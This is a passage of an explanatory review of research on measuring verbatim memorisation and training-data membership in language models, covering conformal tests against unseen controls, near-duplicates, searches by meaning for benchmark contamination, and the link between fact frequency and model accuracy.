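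Such errors can end up in court. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study that reported that fine-tuned models reproduce large parts of copyrighted books. The study's main measure counted matches of only five words, and its prompts summarised the passages in such detail that they could have supplied some of the matching words. The study also didn't test the procedure on books the models had never seen. Cooper wrote the critique because current and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing the study.

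### Candidates and controls

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison with unseen text into a statistical test. They compare the passages under test, called candidates, with other passages, called controls. The controls should resemble the candidates in source, format and length but must be non-members, meaning that the training data doesn't contain them. If the candidates are Wikipedia passages from before a model's training cutoff, Wikipedia passages from after it would be suitable controls.

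A passage with one comma changed is in effect the same passage, so the researcher has to decide how close a copy must be to count. One common measure is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one passage into the other. A passage is a member if the training data contains anything within the chosen distance of it. A valid control therefore can't have even a near-copy in the training data.

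Every passage then gets a score, usually the probability that the model gives to the rest of the passage after seeing its opening. The prompts and settings must be the same for candidates and controls. With N controls, a candidate's p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

A low p-value means that few controls did as well as the candidate.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has memorised a passage from an encyclopedia entry on J. M. Coetzee. The researcher has 99 controls and will accept a 5% chance of a false positive. The candidate brings the total to 100 passages, and 5% of 100 is 5, so the candidate must score above the fifth-highest control. If the five highest control scores are 0.03, 0.008, 0.002, 0.0007 and 0.0004, the threshold is 0.0004. A score of 0.001 would pass, because only three controls scored at least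 that high. Counting the candidate as well gives a p-value of 4/100. A score of exactly 0.0004 would tie with the fifth control and fail, with a p-value of 6/100.

This works because, if the Coetzee passage were a non-member chosen in the same way as the 99 controls, its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It would therefore have at most a 5% chance of beating the fifth-highest control, however the scores are distributed. Statisticians call this a conformal test. For an error rate α and N controls, the threshold is the Kth-highest control score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down. With 99 controls, the strictest possible error rate is 1%, which requires the candidate to beat every control. An error rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

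The 5% is an average over all the sets of controls the researcher could have drawn. Cooper and colleagues give a formula for how much the actual false-positive rate varies between sets. With 99 independently drawn controls, the rate would be between roughly 2% and 10% for 95% of sets. The 5% guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so a researcher who tested 1,000 non-members should expect about 50 false positives.

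### Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the model's cutoff in December 2023. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. They prompted the model with 50 tokens of each passage and had it generate the next 10 or 50.

They first had the model choose the most likely token at every step and checked whether it reproduced the passage exactly. For 10-token continuations, it reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive floor, the rate at which the same test would flag unseen text, was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be ordinary predictability, though the comparison can't identify which passages. For 50-token continuations, the model reproduced only 0.74% of the training passages,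 but the floor was 0.04%. Even that floor was too high, because it came from a single control that turned out to contain older text.

Very short continuations are almost useless as evidence. When the model predicted only one token, it was right for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls.

To correct for predictability, Cooper and colleagues define the calibrated memorisation rate:

calibrated memorisation rate = share of members above the threshold − share of non-members above it

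In practice, researchers subtract the error rate that the controls guarantee, because nobody can score every text the model never saw. If the controls are well matched, the result is a lower bound on how much the model has memorised, since some memorised passages score below the threshold.

Exact reproduction is all or nothing, so it doesn't let the researcher choose an error rate. For a fairer comparison between lengths, Cooper and colleagues scored each continuation by its probability when the model samples from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. They then set an error rate of about 0.1% for both lengths:

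| | 10-token continuation | 50-token continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor for exact reproduction | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed to pass at a 0.1% error rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Calibrated memorisation rate at that error rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

Some unseen 10-token continuations are so predictable that a training passage stands out only if the model is almost certain to reproduce its continuation. Almost no unseen 50-token continuation has a substantial probability, so a training passage stands out even if the model has only a one in 100,000 chance of reproducing its continuation. The 50-token continuations therefore gave evidence of memorisation for more passages, although the model reproduced far fewer of them exactly.

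The result depends heavily on the controls. A detailed check found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff, since new Wikipedia entries sometimes reuse old material. Such controls tend to raise the threshold and hide real memorisation. At the strictest error rate, where a candidate must beat every control, removing those 12 increased the calibrated rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. Poor matching can also make the controls harder to predict than the candidates, which sets the threshold too low and produces false positives.

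Earlier researchers had made similar comparisons as informal checks. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, compared Enron emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B with 10,000 unseen emails from a different collection. They counted an email as reproduced if the model had at least a 10% chance of generating it within a given number of attempts. Even with a very large number of attempts, under 1% of the unseen emails counted as reproduced, compared with over 5% of the training emails. However, the two collections may differ in other ways that affect how predictable the emails are.

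### How much of a book is memorised

Comparison with unseen text can test whether a model memorised a single document. Cooper and colleagues studied four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, pairing each with a book that the same author published after the model's training cutoff. One pair was Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* (2003) and *The Secret of Secrets* (2025). For each pair, they scored every overlapping 50-token stretch of both books, giving the model the preceding 50 tokens as context.

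The researchers first removed passages that the newer book had quoted from older sources. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for instance, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model has surely seen. They then set the threshold for each pair at the highest remaining score in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten. This method has no guaranteed error rate, because the stretches of text overlap and are not a random sample from a larger population.

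By this measure, the model had memorised 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of Collins's *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. It had memorised almost none of Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, although that book was also in its training data. The evidence is much stronger for some of the memorised text than for the rest. When Cooper and colleagues raised the threshold by a factor of 100,000, the figure for *The Da Vinci Code* fell to 55.6%.

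The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was a probability of 10⁻²¹. That is less extreme than it sounds, because it works out at about 0.38 per token over 50 tokens. A model that gives each token of a thriller that probability is predicting it unusually well. But it would hardly ever write the whole stretch. The chance of producing a passage of probability p at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

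If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of at least one success requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for passages that pass the comparison and that someone could realistically get the model to produce. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* met both conditions. Another 56% or so left a detectable trace in the model's probabilities, but a user sampling from the model would be very unlikely to see that text word for word.

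### Measures that don't need unseen text

Good controls are hard to find, so some researchers have tried to measure predictability in other ways. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, compare the probability of a continuation after its own opening with its average probability after random openings from the training data. A model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" only because that is a common placeholder name, which is also fairly likely in many other contexts. They count a continuation as memorised if it is much more likely after its own opening than after the random ones.

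In the largest OPT and Llama models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an earlier criterion would have labelled memorised did not meet this one. On 50 passages and a small model, this measure had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation, which requires retraining the model without the passage. The method takes little compute because it needs only the finished model, but it can wrongly count text as memorised when the text is predictable from its own opening. For example, the numbers from 26 to 50 are very likely after the numbers from 1 to 25 and very unlikely after a random sentence, so a model that can count would seem to have memorised them.

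In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use a second model as the baseline, generally a larger one trained on much more data. They measure, in bits, how much better the model under test predicts a passage than the baseline does. If the baseline gives the passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the model gives it 2⁻⁶⁰, the model has memorised 40 bits of it. If the baseline predicts the passage at least as well, the figure is zero. A question about the value of 2¹⁰⁰, with its answer, would therefore score few bits if the baseline could calculate the answer. The method underestimates memorisation if the larger model has memorised the passage too.

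Ghosh and colleagues apply a stricter standard. They count a string as memorised only if the model predicts it better than it ever could by learning the language from other strings. Like counterfactual memorisation, this test requires retraining.

### Completing text that researchers had removed

The main challenge to using reproduction as evidence of memorisation comes from Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025; not the Liu who led the infini-gram work), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents.

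Next, they deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. It still completed about 40% of them. They repeated the experiment with stricter filters. The strictest deleted any stretch of the training data that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, which removed about 31% of the corpus. The model trained on the remaining text still completed about 1% of the sequences.

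Most of the examples that survived the weakest filter are text that appears across the web with small changes. One is the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The filter had removed exact copies, but the training data still contained versions with different punctuation or a few words missing. Another is an advertisement for custom essays, which appears on many pages with a different topic each time. The examples that survived the strictest filter are mostly patterns, such as the alphabet, the ten times table and lists of consecutive dates.

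Liu and colleagues randomly chose a few passages that models still reproduced after the passages had been deleted from the training data. They searched the original data for similar texts and found near-duplicates of every one. They found no case in which a model had composed a long, unpredictable passage that happened to match a deleted one. The search took too much computation to repeat for thousands of sequences, so rare exceptions are possible.

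They also tried the reverse, training existing models to complete a text without showing them an intact copy. They chose recent passages of about 1,000 characters, including part of a *New York Times* article and part of a Google blog post about a quantum computing chip. They made as many as 2,000 damaged copies of each passage and trained Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on them. One method replaced some tokens with random ones, in different places in each copy. Another randomly switched letters between upper and lower case. A person can still read "THIS Is A stRinG", but a tokeniser splits it into quite different tokens from "This is a string".

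Both methods worked well. Even a Qwen model with 500 million parameters could write out one of the texts word for word after training on copies in which about half the tokens were random. A third method, which hid short fragments of the text among random tokens, mostly failed when the fragments were 25 tokens long. Larger models generally did better. Training sometimes took only a few dozen steps.

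By the usual definition, a text is in the training data if the two share a run of n tokens, for some chosen n. The damaged copies may share no run of that length with the original, so an n-gram search would count the text as absent from the training data even though the model can recite it. Liu and colleagues conclude that membership should also cover a text's neighbours in the training data, which they call "soft membership".

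### Whether a near-copy counts

Cooper and colleagues reply that a model that has trained on near-copies of a passage has, for practical purposes, trained on the passage. If so, a model that completes the Sixth Amendment after exact copies were removed from its training data is showing ordinary memorisation. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on a large enough corpus without duplicates completed training passages no more often than test passages, and concluded that all of those completions were due to generalisation. Cooper and colleagues raise the same objection to this conclusion, pointing out that Morris and colleagues had not removed test passages that had near-copies in the training data.

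Near-copies are common enough to matter. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 10% of the sequences that occur exactly 32 times in the Pile also have more than 32 near-copies there. The true numbers must be higher, because the search covered only sequences that had exact duplicates. So removing every exact copy of a passage may remove less than half of the text the model could learn it from.

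This reply refutes the claim that the deletion experiment makes reproduction worthless as evidence, but Liu and colleagues didn't claim that much. They report that completion and membership mostly coincide, and they explain the exceptions by near-duplicates and simple patterns, much as Cooper and colleagues do. They mainly criticise the n-gram definition of membership, and their evidence against it is sound. An exact search with infini-gram or OLMoTrace can fail to find a text that the model learned from damaged or slightly altered copies. Deleting a passage from the training data also doesn't guarantee that a retrained model can't write it, which matters to anyone who wants to remove private or copyrighted text.

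Allowing for near-copies doesn't fully solve the definition problem either. In their book experiments, Cooper and colleagues treated two passages as nearly the same if they differed by at most five tokens. Two of the essay advertisements with different topics differ by more than that, so each could count as a non-member even if the training data contained hundreds of the others. A model that completes one has memorised the template and copied the topic from the prompt. Whether that counts as memorising the passage depends on the tolerance, which has no obviously correct value. A token-based measure would also treat the copies with scrambled capitals as unrelated to the original.

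Templates and patterns are a problem for the conformal test too. Cooper and colleagues argue that whatever makes text predictable will raise the scores of the controls and the candidates alike. This is true on average, if both groups contain the same proportion of predictable text. But suppose that one in 2,000 unseen passages is an alphabetical list and the researcher has set an error rate of 0.1%. The lists can all score above the threshold without breaking the guarantee, because they make up only 0.05% of the unseen passages. The test would then classify every unseen alphabetical list as memorised. A claim about a particular passage is therefore convincing only if the controls are about as formulaic as that passage.

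### What the test leaves open

Failing the test is not evidence that a model hasn't memorised a passage, because a different prompt might bring the passage out and the test limits only false positives. At an error rate of 0.1%, more than 97% of the 50-token Wikipedia continuations failed, even though they all came from the training data. This doesn't mean the model learned nothing from those entries.

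Some texts have no good controls. Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in the training data of every large model, and there will be no new ones to compare them with. Cooper and colleagues suggest using other unseen detective stories, or unseen English prose in general, and saying so when reporting the result. Controls are also hard to find for an encyclopedia entry on Coetzee. Few entries on Nobel-winning novelists first appeared after any recent cutoff, and new entries on less famous writers may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

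A more basic limitation is that the test concerns wording, while the question about Coetzee's birthplace concerns a fact. Testing a longer passage than "Cape Town" would give the test more power but would not separate the explanations. If a model gives a high probability to the rest of a paragraph that mentions Coetzee's birthplace, novels and Nobel Prize, it may have memorised the paragraph, or it may have learned these facts from hundreds of other documents, which would make the names and dates in the paragraph easier to predict.

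The controls can't remove this advantage, because they were written after the cutoff and often describe people and events that the model could not have learned about. Some of the gap between the Wikipedia entries from before and after the cutoff may therefore reflect the model's knowledge of their subjects rather than memorisation of their text. The effect is probably small when the model has to reproduce 50 tokens exactly, since knowing the facts is seldom enough to predict that much wording. It could be larger for short continuations and for tests that count small differences in probability as evidence.

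Conversely, a model can give a very low probability to an oddly phrased sentence in a biography, even if it has stored every fact in the sentence. Such a model could fail the test on every biography of Coetzee and still give his birthplace correctly, however the question was worded.

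## Searching for passages that say the same thing in other words

Suppose a model writes "J. M. Coetzee was born in Cape Town in 1940", and one of its training documents contains the sentence "Cape Town was the birthplace, in 1940, of the author of *Disgrace*". Both state the same fact, but the longest runs of words they share are "Cape Town" and "in 1940". The model's sentence shares a longer run, "was born in", with "Nadine Gordimer was born in Springs in 1923", which is about someone else. A search for the longest exact match would therefore return the wrong document.

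### How search by meaning works

A search by meaning starts by splitting the training data into chunks, because a single description of a long document would blur the many things it is about. An embedding model, which is a neural network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, then turns each chunk into a vector (a list of numbers). It does the same with the model's output. The usual measure of how close two vectors are is their cosine similarity:

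cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The denominator multiplies their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts are barely related.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the embedding model gives the sentence about Coetzee's birth the vector (2, 1, 2), which has a length of 3. All the vectors in this table are invented and also have a length of 3:

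| Training text | Longest run shared with the output | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Town was the birthplace, in 1940, of the author of *Disgrace* | 2 words | (2, 2, 1) | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Nadine Gordimer was born in Springs in 1923 | 3 words | (2, −1, 2) | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| Fold the flour into the beaten eggs | none | (−2, 2, 1) | 0/9 = 0 |

The program keeps the highest-scoring chunks as a shortlist. The sentence about Gordimer would probably be on it, since it is also about the birth of a South African novelist. So a judge, either a person or another language model, finally reads each pair and decides whether the two texts say the same thing. In this case, the judge has to know who wrote *Disgrace*.

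### Matching word by word

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between exact search and embedding whole passages. The program gives each word its own vector and looks for phrases whose words are close to those of the query, in the same order, allowing for a few extra or missing words. The number of possible variants multiplies with every word, so the program builds them one word at a time and drops any beginning that doesn't occur in the corpus. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds. An exact search of that corpus for "olympics gold medalist" would find 838 occurrences but miss the 95,816 occurrences of "olympic gold medalist".

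Yoneda and colleagues used the program to look for 2,564 questions from seven language model tests. Exact matching flagged 338 of them, and the looser search flagged another 36. The researchers read those 36 and judged 29 to be real matches. In 18 of the 29, the difference was small, such as an added comma, and in the other 11 the training data had the same problem with different numbers.

The program can't match "U.S." with "United States", because it compares single words. It would also miss the sentence about the author of *Disgrace*. Finding that kind of rewording requires embeddings of whole passages, which take much more computation.

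### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

The most thorough search by meaning in an open model's training data comes from Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They embedded all of Olmo 3 Instruct's post-training data, but only a random 1% of the data from its earlier training. This came to about 260 gigabytes of text and took two days on eight GPUs. At that rate, embedding everything would take the same machines around 200 days and cost about $77,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, far less than training the model again.

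They searched for test questions rather than facts. They define a semantic duplicate as a training item that is worded differently from a test question but would teach a model enough to solve it, and they call training on such items "soft contamination". The definition covers much more than paraphrase. For example, one question in MBPP, a test of simple Python programming, asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The search matched it to an exercise about finding the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the two problems have the same solution.

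For each test question, Spiesberger and colleagues took up to 100 candidates from each of five training datasets and had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether they were duplicates. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs that Flash accepted. The researchers also labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure Flash's errors. Flash accepted at least 96% of the pairs labelled exact or equivalent, and at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. But when the training problem was a more general version of the test question, it missed 30.4% of the pairs for CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and 16.5% for MBPP.

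Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because the judge missed more duplicates than it invented and they had searched only a small part of the pretraining data. But a single false match is enough to count a problem as contaminated, and each problem had up to 500 candidates. If the judging was wrong about just 1% of 500 non-duplicates, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be

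1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The recheck should have removed many such errors. For 90% of the MBPP problems, the single closest match was already a duplicate, which also supports the MBPP result. This was true of only 28% of the CodeForces problems, so the CodeForces total depends more on how accurate the judging was.

Cosine similarity alone would not have identified duplicates reliably. Almost no pairs scoring below 0.35 were duplicates, but only 60% to 85% of those above 0.8 were. Rewordings were a minority of the duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by type, and paraphrases in the same language made up 10% of the CodeForces pairs and 19% of the MBPP pairs. The largest group was different problems that the same algorithm solves, which made up 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs.

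The filters that developers use to keep test questions out of their training data would have caught few of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt several published filters and ran them on the pairs they had found. The most effective was GPT-4's filter, which looks for shared strings of 50 characters and removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

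Some developers now search by meaning too, but only in their smaller datasets. *IronLLM* (2026), which presents a family of compact models, reports that the fine-tuning data was checked with embeddings, a language model as judge and human inspection, while the pretraining data was checked for shared 5-grams.

### Whether semantic duplicates change what a model can do

Finding a duplicate doesn't show that it affected the model, so Spiesberger and colleagues also ran training experiments. They split each test in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on copies or rewordings of one half (the "seen" questions), and then tested it on both halves. Besides MBPP, they used murder mysteries from a test called MuSR and logic puzzles from one called ZebraLogic. As a control, they fine-tuned the model on the training texts with the highest cosine similarity to the test questions that were not duplicates.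 The figures are percentages of correct answers, with the seen half before the unseen half:

| Fine-tuned on | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 37 | 46 |
| Exact copies of the seen half | 88 / 87 | 48 / 43 | 63 / 49 |
| Semantic duplicates of the seen half | 86–88 / 86–88 | 28–39 / 28–37 | 55 / 54 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | 65–69 | 23 | 49 |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates helped about as much as exact copies, and they helped just as much on questions whose duplicates the model had not seen, so the model must have learned something about solving this kind of mystery, not just the answers to particular ones. On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the copied questions, while semantic duplicates raised scores by similar amounts on the halves with and without duplicates in training. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and the most heavily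 altered ones lowered scores. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of about half the puzzles, an error that its developers have since fixed.

Similar texts that weren't duplicates gave no real gain on any of the three tests. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that sharing a topic isn't enough to raise scores. This control is weaker than it looks for MuSR, because the closest texts in the training data had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 to the mysteries. Part of the gain from duplicates on MuSR also came from the worked solutions that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written for them. Scores were 4 to 5 points lower when a weaker model wrote the solutions.

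The researchers describe the gains as "shallow generalization", meaning they extend to other questions in the same test but not to related tests. The evidence that they don't extend to related tests is weak. The related test for MuSR was a set of detective stories called TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing would give about 24%. A model that scores so close to chance may fail to improve for many reasons. For ZebraLogic, the comparison was with science questions, which have little in common with logic puzzles. The best-matched pair was MBPP and HumanEval, which are both programming tests. The gains did carry over there, as fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score from 55% to 67%.

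In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues added MuSR duplicates to ordinary fine-tuning data at a more realistic rate of 4 duplicates of each mystery per 10,000 training examples. They based this rate on the Olmo 3 data, where 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches to an MBPP problem were duplicates. After ten passes over the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen mysteries than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, over half the gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The experiment was also less natural than the rate suggests, because duplicating 125 mysteries at once made 5% of the fine-tuning examples duplicates, and the researchers had found no duplicates of MuSR in the real data.

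### Two ways of measuring the same resemblance

The choice between comparing strings and comparing meanings also affects estimates of how much a model has memorised. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, had the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 generate text and looked for the closest match to each piece among the 939,000 examples from one stage of its post-training. They measured closeness in two ways. One was the cosine similarity of embeddings, and the other was a string score:

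string similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed) / (length of the longer text)

In one case, the model wrote a multiple-choice question about the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. The training data contained the same question with the same correct answer, 5184, but different wrong options. The pair had a string similarity of 0.699, well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for approximate memorisation, but an embedding similarity of 0.986, above the threshold of 0.95 that the researchers set. They estimate that string matching undercounts memorisation by a factor of at least ten across all the generated text. String scores also tended to be lower for longer texts.

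Barbero and colleagues chose the 0.95 threshold by looking at examples, and a different choice would change the estimate. High embedding scores were also normal for this model's output, with the best matches averaging 0.857 and 0.892 in two samples of 1,000 generated texts. They didn't run the same comparison on similar examples that the model had never seen, so it isn't clear how often a new maths question would score above 0.95 against one of 939,000 others.

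For the multiple-choice question, a shared mistake is better evidence than either score. The worked solution in the training data had lost its superscripts, so 6⁴ appeared as "64". The model's solution contained the same mistake, which would be hard to explain if the model were simply doing the calculation.

Measuring by meaning doesn't always reveal more than measuring by wording. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) tested whether models are better at labelling datasets whose text they can reproduce. It used one measure of shared word sequences and two of shared meaning, and all three correlated negatively with accuracy. The measures of meaning therefore gave no sign of a positive connection that rewording had hidden.

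### How much a near-copy counts

Fuzzy duplicates, which are copies with a few tokens changed, added or moved, fall between exact copies and free paraphrases. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences they collected from the Pile have at least one fuzzy duplicate with no more than four tokens replaced. The later version of their paper, *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, measures how these duplicates affect a model.

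The researchers inserted artificial 100-token passages into the training data of four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, along with altered copies of each passage. They then tested how well a model's probabilities distinguished the inserted passages from similar ones that they had left out. By repeating this with different numbers of exact copies, they could work out how many exact copies an altered copy was worth:

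| Altered copy | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

A copy with 15 random replacements hardly makes sense, yet it helped the model memorise the original more than any of the paraphrases did. The paraphrases seem to have worked mainly through the words they kept. GPT-4o's shared the most four-token sequences with the original and added the most to its memorisation, while Llama's shared the fewest and added the least. The researchers conclude that this kind of memorisation is mostly syntactic, not semantic, but add that larger models, or models trained from scratch on such data, might behave differently.

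This is compatible with the finding that semantic duplicates of the MuSR mysteries were as good as exact copies. The MuSR tests measured whether a model could give correct answers, while the Mosaic Memory tests measured whether it had become familiar with a particular string of tokens, which a paraphrase does little to achieve. A document that says in unusual words that Coetzee was born in Cape Town may therefore do almost nothing to help a model recite his encyclopedia entry and still help it answer a question about his birthplace. Models do keep some trace of the wording, however. *Hubble* (2025) reports that models began to prefer the version of a sentence they had trained on to a paraphrase after as few as four repetitions.

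Many near-copies survive the removal of duplicate documents. The Mosaic Memory paper looked at passages that occur about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens from which its makers had already removed near-identical documents. On average, each passage had about 4,000 further near-copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Many came from templates, such as the Wikipedia articles on French communes, which differ in little more than the name and a few details.

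### From an equivalent passage to the source of an answer

When many passages in the training data state the same fact, such as Coetzee's birthplace, finding one equivalent to a model's answer doesn't show that the answer is a paraphrase of it. Similarity scores can't identify which passage, if any, the model paraphrased, because the top match is only the passage closest to the answer in wording and subject.

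Similarity scores don't involve the model. The cosine similarity between an answer and a document would be the same if the model had never trained on that document, so the score can't measure what the document contributed. It can even rank documents that contributed to the answer below ones that didn't. If a model had inferred Coetzee's birthplace from one page that named the hospital and another that gave the hospital's location, a page that stated the birthplace directly would still score higher than either.

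The inference is safer when few texts would contain the shared content. If only one page in the corpus gives a village poet's date of birth, that date is wrong, and the model repeats it, the page is a likely source. As with exact matches, it would also help to run the same search on a similar collection that the model had never trained on. If the best matches there were just as close, the matches in the training data would be no evidence of paraphrase.

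A search that finds no equivalent passage rules out paraphrase only if it was thorough. A search of a random 1% sample, like the one from Olmo 3's pretraining data, has a 99% chance of missing a fact that the corpus states once. Even a fact stated in 50 separate documents has a 61% chance of being missing from the sample (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

### Whether models only retrieve

Spiesberger and colleagues relate their work to the view that language models do "approximate retrieval", citing the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, among others. On this view, a language model reconstructs a probable continuation word by word, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. Some of the model's outputs are then in effect blends of the training texts most similar to the prompt. The gains on unseen mysteries fit this view, since the duplicates gave the model more similar text to draw on, but they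 fit equally well with the model having learned a method for solving mysteries.

Proofs of open mathematical problems are harder to explain as retrieval. In 2026, AI models proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and computers checked the proofs step by step. Nobody had proved these conjectures before, so the training data can't have contained a proof in any wording. The models may have retrieved known techniques and combined them, as human mathematicians often do, but that is different from retrieving the answer itself.

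Success in mathematics is evidence about how models reason, but much weaker evidence about how they recall facts. A model can calculate that 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 is 5184 without having seen the question, but it needs information about Coetzee to work out where he was born. Unless it guesses, its answer must depend on something in its training data, whether one biography or several hundred.

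## Do the model's probabilities follow the frequencies in its corpus

If several hundred documents contributed to an answer, finding the one that most resembles it explains little, but counting them may explain more. A model that gets its facts from its training data should do better on facts that the data mentions often, and researchers can check this without identifying the source of any single answer. The result is harder to interpret, because repetition should help a model both recite a passage and learn a fact.

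### Document counts and correct answers

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used an entity linker, a program that identifies which person or place a name refers to, so "Alighieri" counted as Dante. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text this way took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

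Models answered more questions correctly when more documents in the corpus mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the 2022 multilingual model BLOOM-176B was right about 25% of the time when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% of the time when there were around 10,000. Counts of documents that mention only the subject, or only the answer, predicted accuracy less well. They correlated with accuracy overall, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

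The counts are rough. The researchers read one randomly chosen document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% didn't help.

Questions about rare facts weren't themselves harder to understand or answer. Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered questions from another collection, Natural Questions, with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Rare facts could still be harder to learn for some other reason, such as unusual names.

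The strongest evidence comes from a retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a web corpus. They then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency range, deleted all the documents relevant to them, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had had many relevant documents, and about as badly on questions that had had few. It also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but that is unlikely to explain a loss concentrated in the questions with the most deleted documents.

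The model therefore needed at least some of those documents. The experiment can't show whether the model had memorised their sentences or learned their facts, because removing the documents would make it fail in either case.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated that BLOOM would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The estimate assumes that future models would differ from BLOOM only in size, so it can't be used to judge current ones.

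Newer work combines frequency with model size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, had 38 models list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from very broad to very narrow, and checked 8,913 references for accuracy. They fitted this formula to 16 of the models, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and the data determine α, β and γ. Under this formula, more parameters can make up for fewer publications on a topic. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

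S comes from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, not from any model's training data. A topic with more publications also has more references to choose from, so S doesn't measure how often each one appeared in training. References are also an ambiguous test of knowledge. The same title, authors and year appear in nearly the same form in many bibliographies, so a model could produce a correct reference by reproducing memorised text.

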